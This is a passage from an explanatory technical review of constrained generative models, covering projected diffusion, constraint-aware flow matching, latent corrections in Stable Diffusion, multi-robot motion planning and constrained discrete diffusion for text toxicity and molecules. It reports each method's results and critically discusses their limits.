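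In the other test, the protein had to stay inside a box and out of a cone-shaped region. All of the new method's structures satisfied the constraint and 97.8 percent were usable, compared with 24.2 percent for the best alternative. The new method also used that alternative's guidance techniques, so the gain does not come entirely from correcting and renoising. All these figures come from software checks of the structures, not laboratory tests.

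The paper, also by PDM's authors, includes a direct comparison with PDM on the box-and-cone task. With only the box and cone as constraints, PDM satisfied them every time but produced no realistic structures, because atoms piled up along the boundaries. This is the boundary effect from the one-dimensional example, here in a realistic problem. When the researchers added the local geometry, the projection never converged.

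Their repair may not transfer to every problem. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe tested a similar version of PPR that projects the clean prediction and then adds noise. On the wave equation, its solutions had sharp jumps and none met the tolerance. The protein method constrains local geometry to prevent similar breaks, and users in other fields would need equivalent constraints. The protein method's theorems concern the distance to the feasible set, not the distribution of the designs. They also require a regularity condition that the authors acknowledge may not hold for proteins.

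In *MintFlow*, Park, Kan and colleagues (2026) intervene even less. They generate a complete sample, calculate the smallest change to an intermediate state that should make the output feasible, and rerun the sampler from there. The calculation is approximate, so some violation can remain, but repeating it reduces the error. They also bound how far the outputs can move from the original distribution. This bound is useful for realism, but small movements do not guarantee that the samples follow the constrained distribution. In the x ≥ 1 example, final-step projection moves each sample by the least possible amount and still puts most of them at the boundary.

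### Putting the projection into training

A network trained without constraints has not learned to make predictions that remain realistic after projection. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026) address this in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* by training the network with the projection in place. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries a point of random noise to a training example, usually along a straight line. A solver then generates a sample by starting from new noise and following the predicted velocities.

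The ordinary training loss is equivalent to the squared distance between the predicted endpoint and the real example. The new loss first projects the prediction:

loss = ‖P(predicted endpoint) − real example‖²

Suppose the feasible set is the horizontal axis and the real example is (0, 0). Predictions of (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same ordinary loss. Projection moves (0, 1) to (0, 0) but leaves (1, 0) unchanged, so the new loss penalizes only (1, 0). The network therefore learns to avoid errors that projection can't repair.

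To train this way, the program must calculate how a change in the prediction affects the projected result. It runs a solver for a fixed number of steps and passes gradients back through them. Sampling still includes projections, in the same form as Physics-Constrained Flow Matching (PCFM), a 2025 method by Utkarsh Utkarsh and colleagues. Comparing the new method with PCFM isolates the effect of training, while the comparison with PDM, which the authors adapted to a flow-matching network, also involves a different sampler. Lower values are better throughout the table.

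| Task and measure | PDM | PCFM | Constraint-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porosity: squared error | 0.432 | 0.500 | 0.369 |
| Porosity: constraint violation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind: error in the mean | 0.0485 | 0.0485 | 0.0460 |
| Wind: error in the variance | 0.413 | 0.417 | 0.473 |
| Wind: constraint violation | 0.00268 | 0.00459 | 0.00036 |

The porosity task used images of sandstone, and the paper again describes its constraint as convex. The wind constraint specifies how closely wind speeds at different places and times should vary together. On the wind task, constraint-aware training reduced the violation to about a seventh of PDM's, but its error in the variance was about 15 percent larger. Christopher and colleagues suggest that the network may suppress highly variable wind patterns to avoid unstable projections. If so, the samples lose some of the natural variation that a wind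 model needs to reproduce, so it makes sense to check their spread as well as their average error.

These results come from putting the constraint in the training loss rather than the forward process, so they don't refute the 2024 conjecture that constraints in the forward process would do more harm than good. The paths from noise to data can still pass through infeasible points, and the projection applies only to the predicted endpoint. Training takes more compute because every prediction needs a projection, but users can reduce the compute needed by fine-tuning an existing model.

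Constraint-aware training also changes the network, which PDM does not, but a new condition may not always require retraining. On four physics problems with initial or boundary conditions that were absent from training, its error in the mean was lower than PCFM's on three and higher on the fourth.

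## Fioretto's program: constraints on images, robots and text

In *Constraint-Aware Generative Models*, a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, Fioretto warned that generative models often break physical principles, conservation laws or safety constraints. He said the resulting designs may be "impractical, unstable, or even hazardous". On his group's project page, *Constraint-Aware Diffusion for Scientific Applications*, he proposes enforcing constraints during sampling. He argues that filtering out bad outputs afterwards wastes computation and reduces diversity, and that retraining a large model for each new set of rules is too expensive. He also writes that enforcing constraints during sampling does not reduce diversity, although the 2024 experiments did not measure diversity separately.

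Fioretto's group studies how to make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, comply with constraints, physical principles and safety standards. It also studies how to make machine-learning and decision-making systems respect safety, privacy and fairness.

Fioretto taught a course on the subject in spring 2026, University of Virginia's *Constrained-Aware Generative AI*. Its first lecture defines the ideal output distribution as

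π(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λφ(x)) · 1{x ∈ C}

Here p is the model's own distribution. The last factor is 1 for feasible outputs and 0 for all others, so it enforces the hard constraints. The middle factor handles softer requirements by making an output less likely as its penalty φ grows. The course covers physical laws and grammars, but also "preference-based" constraints such as toxicity and helpfulness, which are much harder to write down.

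Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025) state the program most generally in *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*. They write each rule as a yes-or-no test and, after every sampling step, look for the nearest output that passes all the tests. They argue that this makes outputs "certifiably consistent" with the user's rules, even for properties absent from the training data. The formal guarantee covers only convex sets, so it does not apply to most of their examples.

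DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave the paper one of five $100,000 awards at a conference on neuro-symbolic systems in May 2025. According to the University of Virginia (2025), the awards support bold, high-risk ideas even when the methods or results are at an early stage. The award is therefore weak evidence of how well the idea already works.

PDM needs a rule that applies directly to the sample and a projection that a solver can compute. Fioretto's group has since worked on problems that lack one or the other.

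### Images: correcting a compressed representation

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, runs the diffusion process on a compressed representation of the picture, called a latent. A second neural network, the decoder, turns the finished latent into an image. This reduces the computation needed for large images, but an engineer can't count a micrograph's dark pixels directly in its latent.

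In *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, Zampini, Christopher and colleagues decode the latent during sampling, measure the violation in the image and pass a correction back through the decoder. Suppose a decoder doubles a single number to produce one pixel, which must be at least 1. A latent of 0.3 gives a pixel of 0.6, which is 0.4 too low. The pixel changes twice as fast as the latent, so the method raises the latent by 0.2. For a real decoder, automatic differentiation computes how each pixel changes with each number in the latent.

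The correction is a proximal step, a softer relative of projection. It looks for the latent y that minimizes

g(D(y)) + ‖D(y) − D(z)‖² / (2λ)

where z is the latent after the ordinary sampling update, D is the decoder and g measures the violation. The second term keeps the corrected image close to the old one, and a larger λ weakens that pull. If g is zero for feasible images and infinite for all others, the step becomes a projection. The program adjusts y until the violation falls below a chosen tolerance, then continues sampling. Like PDM, the method is training-free.

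The nearest feasible image may not come from the nearest latent. In an earlier preprint, Zampini and colleagues (2025) wrote that the step "cannot be generally equated to a projection of the latent". The NeurIPS version treats the step as a projection if the latent space is smooth enough. They also tried decoding the latent, projecting the image and encoding it again, but this produced unusable images.

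On the porosity task from the 2024 paper, now at 1024 × 1024 pixels, the new method never missed the target by more than 10 percent. A conditional version of Stable Diffusion missed by more than that in 68.4 percent of samples. The new method's FID (lower is better) was 13.5, compared with 30.7 for PDM and 10.8 for the conditional model. Most of the improvement in FID over PDM therefore probably comes from Stable Diffusion, and the corrections slightly reduce realism. They also raised the time per image from 10 to 50 seconds.

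#### When only a simulator can check the rule

Zampini and colleagues also designed metamaterials, structures whose shape determines how they deform under load. The user specifies a stress-strain curve, which describes how strongly the material should resist as it is compressed. Checking whether a shape has the right curve requires a simulator, and the one they used, Abaqus, provides no gradients.

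They estimate a gradient by making ten randomly altered copies of the image, simulating each and comparing the results to see which alterations help. (A caption in the appendix describes a simpler method, in which the program keeps the best copy and starts again from there.) In one example, four rounds of this reduced the squared error from about 176 to 1.2.

| Method | Average squared error | Physically invalid shapes |
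|---|---|---|
| Conditional Stable Diffusion | 7.1 | 55% |
| Bastek and Kochmann's specialized video model | 6.4 | 20% |
| Corrections with the simulator | 1.4 | 5% |

Zampini and colleagues say they can reduce the error to any level by running more rounds, but their results suggest limits. For a target outside the range of the training data, the error was still 78.3, compared with 99.6 and 127.3 for the two alternatives. The running time is unclear because they report about 30 seconds per round and 2.5 minutes per design, but also 30 seconds for a single simulation. Five rounds of ten simulations would then take 25 minutes unless the simulations run in parallel.

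#### When a classifier checks the rule

Their last test concerns copyright. They trained an image generator on pictures of two cartoon mice, Mickey Mouse and Jerry from *Tom and Jerry*, and a classifier to tell them apart. When the classifier labels an unfinished image as probably Mickey, the program pushes the image's features towards the centre of the Jerry group. It does this only early in sampling, and the model finishes the image without further correction.

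With this correction, 90 percent of the outputs complied, compared with 71 percent for PDM and 67 percent for the conditional model. The comparison with PDM is uneven because PDM could not produce reasonable images at full size, so the researchers ran it at 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged the results.

One image in ten still showed Mickey, which Zampini and colleagues consider consistent with the classifier's accuracy of just over 87 percent. The rule is also a poor substitute for copyright law. Jerry belongs to a film studio too, so an output that counts as safe here can still infringe copyright. The experiment shows that the method can steer a generator away from one character that a classifier recognizes.

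### Robots: too many rules for an ordinary projection

With several robots, the rules are easy to write but hard to satisfy together. Each robot must keep its distance from every obstacle and every other robot, so nine robots among 20 obstacles must satisfy 216 distance rules at each moment. The set of feasible plans is far from convex, because each pair of robots can pass each other on either side.

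Liang, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models*, found that ordinary projection usually couldn't solve such problems, so they left PDM out of their comparison. Their method, SMD, keeps PDM's sampling loop but computes the projection differently. It always enforces the convex constraints, which fix each robot's start, goal and top speed. It handles the distance constraints with an augmented Lagrangian, which penalizes violations and increases the penalty until the constraints are met.

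Take a robot at position 0 that has to move to position 1. The solver chooses a position y that minimizes

½y² + ν(1 − y) + ½ρ(1 − y)²

The first term penalizes moving the robot. The other two penalize the remaining shortfall, 1 − y, one weighted by ν and the other by ρ. Here ρ = 1 and ν starts at 0.

| Round | Price ν | Best position y | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
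| 3 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

After each round, the program adds ρ times the shortfall to the Lagrange multiplier. With the penalty alone, the robot would stay at 0.5 forever, because moving further would raise the original objective more than it lowered the penalty. The growing multiplier brings the robot as close to 1 as the user wants. SMD also increases ρ as it runs. This example is convex, but with many robots the problem is nonconvex and the solver can get stuck. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory then guarantees only a bound on the best solution.

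They tested SMD on 4,000 problems. On dense maps with nine robots, it found collision-free plans 96 percent of the time. The best learned alternative, MMD, did so 27 percent of the time. MMD plans each robot's path with a diffusion model and resolves conflicts with a search algorithm. In narrow corridors where two robots had to swap places, SMD always succeeded and the other learned methods never did. SMD's network was trained on plans produced by MMD, so the projections evidently let SMD solve many problems that MMD could not.

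Conventional software could also solve these test problems, at least in simplified form. To make sure that every test had a solution, Liang and colleagues first divided the map into a grid and ran a conventional path-finding algorithm, keeping only the problems for which it found a collision-free plan. These plans move robots from cell to cell in fixed time steps, so they aren't ready for real robots, but they solve the hard part, which is deciding where each robot goes and when.

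*Discrete-Guided Diffusion for Scalable and Safe Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Liang, Koenig and Fioretto, 2025), the successor to SMD, uses this division of labour. It combines a grid solver with a constrained diffusion model and splits the planning problem into convex pieces. For example, once a planner has determined that a robot will pass a pillar on the left, it can keep the path inside an obstacle-free rectangle on that side. Projecting onto the rectangle is easy because it is convex. With the route already chosen, the diffusion model mainly has to make the path smooth.

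According to Fioretto's project page, the new method succeeds more than 92 percent of the time on standard benchmarks and handles up to 100 robots, 2.5 times as many as earlier diffusion methods could. On comparable problems, it took 12.2 seconds, compared with 254.3 for SMD. These results are a good reason for a user with many robots to let a conventional solver make the discrete choices first.

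### Text and molecules: projecting probabilities

Words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way a robot's position can, so in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025) change the probabilities of words instead. Their method, CDD, works with language models that start from a fully masked or random sequence and refine all of it over many steps. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word). Most chatbots, by contrast, write one token at a time, so they can't check a rule about the whole text until they have finished it.

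CDD looks for new probabilities y whose most likely tokens form an acceptable sequence and which stay as close as possible to the model's probabilities x. It measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(x‖y) = Σ x(v) · log( x(v) / y(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the rule forbids the first. Changing the probabilities to just under and just over 0.5 makes the second word the most likely, with a divergence of only 0.02. Changing them to 0.1 and 0.9 would also satisfy the rule, but with a divergence of 0.75. CDD makes the smaller change, which leaves later steps more freedom.

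Picking the most likely token is a discontinuous operation with no useful gradient, so the program replaces it with a smooth approximation during the search. It then uses the same kind of augmented Lagrangian as SMD, with KL divergence in place of distance.

Some rules can be enforced without a search. For questions such as how many Rs are in "strawberry", an ordinary program counts the letters and CDD makes the correct number the most likely token. CDD never got such a question wrong, while the same kind of model without projection failed 54.5 percent of the time. The network did not learn to count, because the correct answer comes from the projection, as with the falling ball in the 2024 paper.

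#### How CDD scores toxicity

Toxicity has no such formula, so Cardei and colleagues trained a classifier on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, merging labels such as "insult" and "severe toxic" into a single toxic category. The classifier has 1.3 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model whose text it scores. CDD changes the text until the classifier's score falls below a threshold, and the violation rates in the table use the same score.

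The researchers gave each model 1,000 opening phrases chosen for their toxicity. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. A separate language model rated coherence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Median perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.2% | 21.6% | 13.1% | 18.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 steered by a toxicity classifier (PPLM) | 16.1% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 34.1 | 18.9 |
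| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 34.9% | 27.8% | 23.1% | 14.6 | 57.1 |
| Diffusion model without projection | 32.1% | 23.2% | 17.2% | 39.8 | 20.0 |
| CDD with a threshold of 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.4 | 20.2 |

CDD eliminated violations with only a modest loss of fluency, but the underlying model already wrote poorly. All the models are tiny by 2026 standards, and Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that the available diffusion language models fall short of large ones. The corrections can also be slow. In a separate test with the same solver settings, half the samples took about 12 seconds or less, but the average was more than four minutes.

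The zeros mean that every text passed the classifier, but some texts could still be harmful, because the classifier can overlook an insult unlike its training examples. CDD may make such mistakes more common, since it keeps changing a text until the classifier accepts it. Human readers, or a second classifier not used in the search, would give a better estimate of the remaining toxicity.

#### Independent checks on molecules

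Cardei and colleagues did use a separate check for molecules. They wanted compounds that a laboratory could make easily, as measured by a standard score from the chemistry software RDKit. The score has no gradient, so they trained a network to approximate it and used that network to guide the search. They then scored the results with RDKit itself and found no violations.

CDD's perfect compliance was a smaller practical advantage than it sounds. At the strictest threshold, all 353 valid molecules from CDD complied. A conventional model with guidance produced 925 valid molecules, of which 11.1 percent broke the rule, leaving about 820 that complied. Only six of those were new, compared with 36 from CDD, but the best alternative diffusion model produced 28 new ones.

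In the neuro-symbolic paper, Christopher and colleagues tried to generate non-toxic molecules, which is a harder goal. They define a molecule as non-toxic if it passes five filters for chemical fragments associated with toxicity or other problems in drugs. When a molecule fails, the program edits it, for example by turning a triple bond into a double or single one. The method produced 474 new molecules that passed all five filters, compared with 132 for the best alternative. The filters are useful for discarding doubtful candidates, but the full set has many more than these five, and a molecule can be poisonous without containing any listed fragment.

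### From a rule to something a program can measure

Even the distance rule for robots is a simplification. SMD's formula applies at each time step but not in between, so two robots could satisfy it while driving through each other if they swapped places within a single step. The size of this error is known, so an engineer can easily calculate from the robots' top speed how short the steps or how wide the safety margin must be.

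No comparable calculation exists for toxicity, where the gap between the score and actual toxicity depends on which comments people labelled and what the classifier learned from them. Christopher and colleagues write in the neuro-symbolic paper that general text toxicity "cannot be explicitly modeled", so they use a learned score. For rules that have an exact test, they suggest using a learned score to guide the search and stopping only when the output passes the test, but toxicity has no such test.

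*Integration Matters* (2026) makes a related objection, that projected diffusion and similar methods need constraints "analytically formulated upfront". The objection is fair to PDM, but less so to the later work, which can use a simulator or a classifier instead of a formula. But the user still has to decide what to measure, and a general-purpose model would need a measure for every kind of harm. Christopher and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that representing complex constraints for large multi-task models remained an open problem.

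A developer can therefore enforce a minimum distance from an obstacle directly, but enforcing "harmless" first requires a score that measures harm. Projection can then keep every output's score below a threshold, and the safety claim depends on how accurately the score measures harm.
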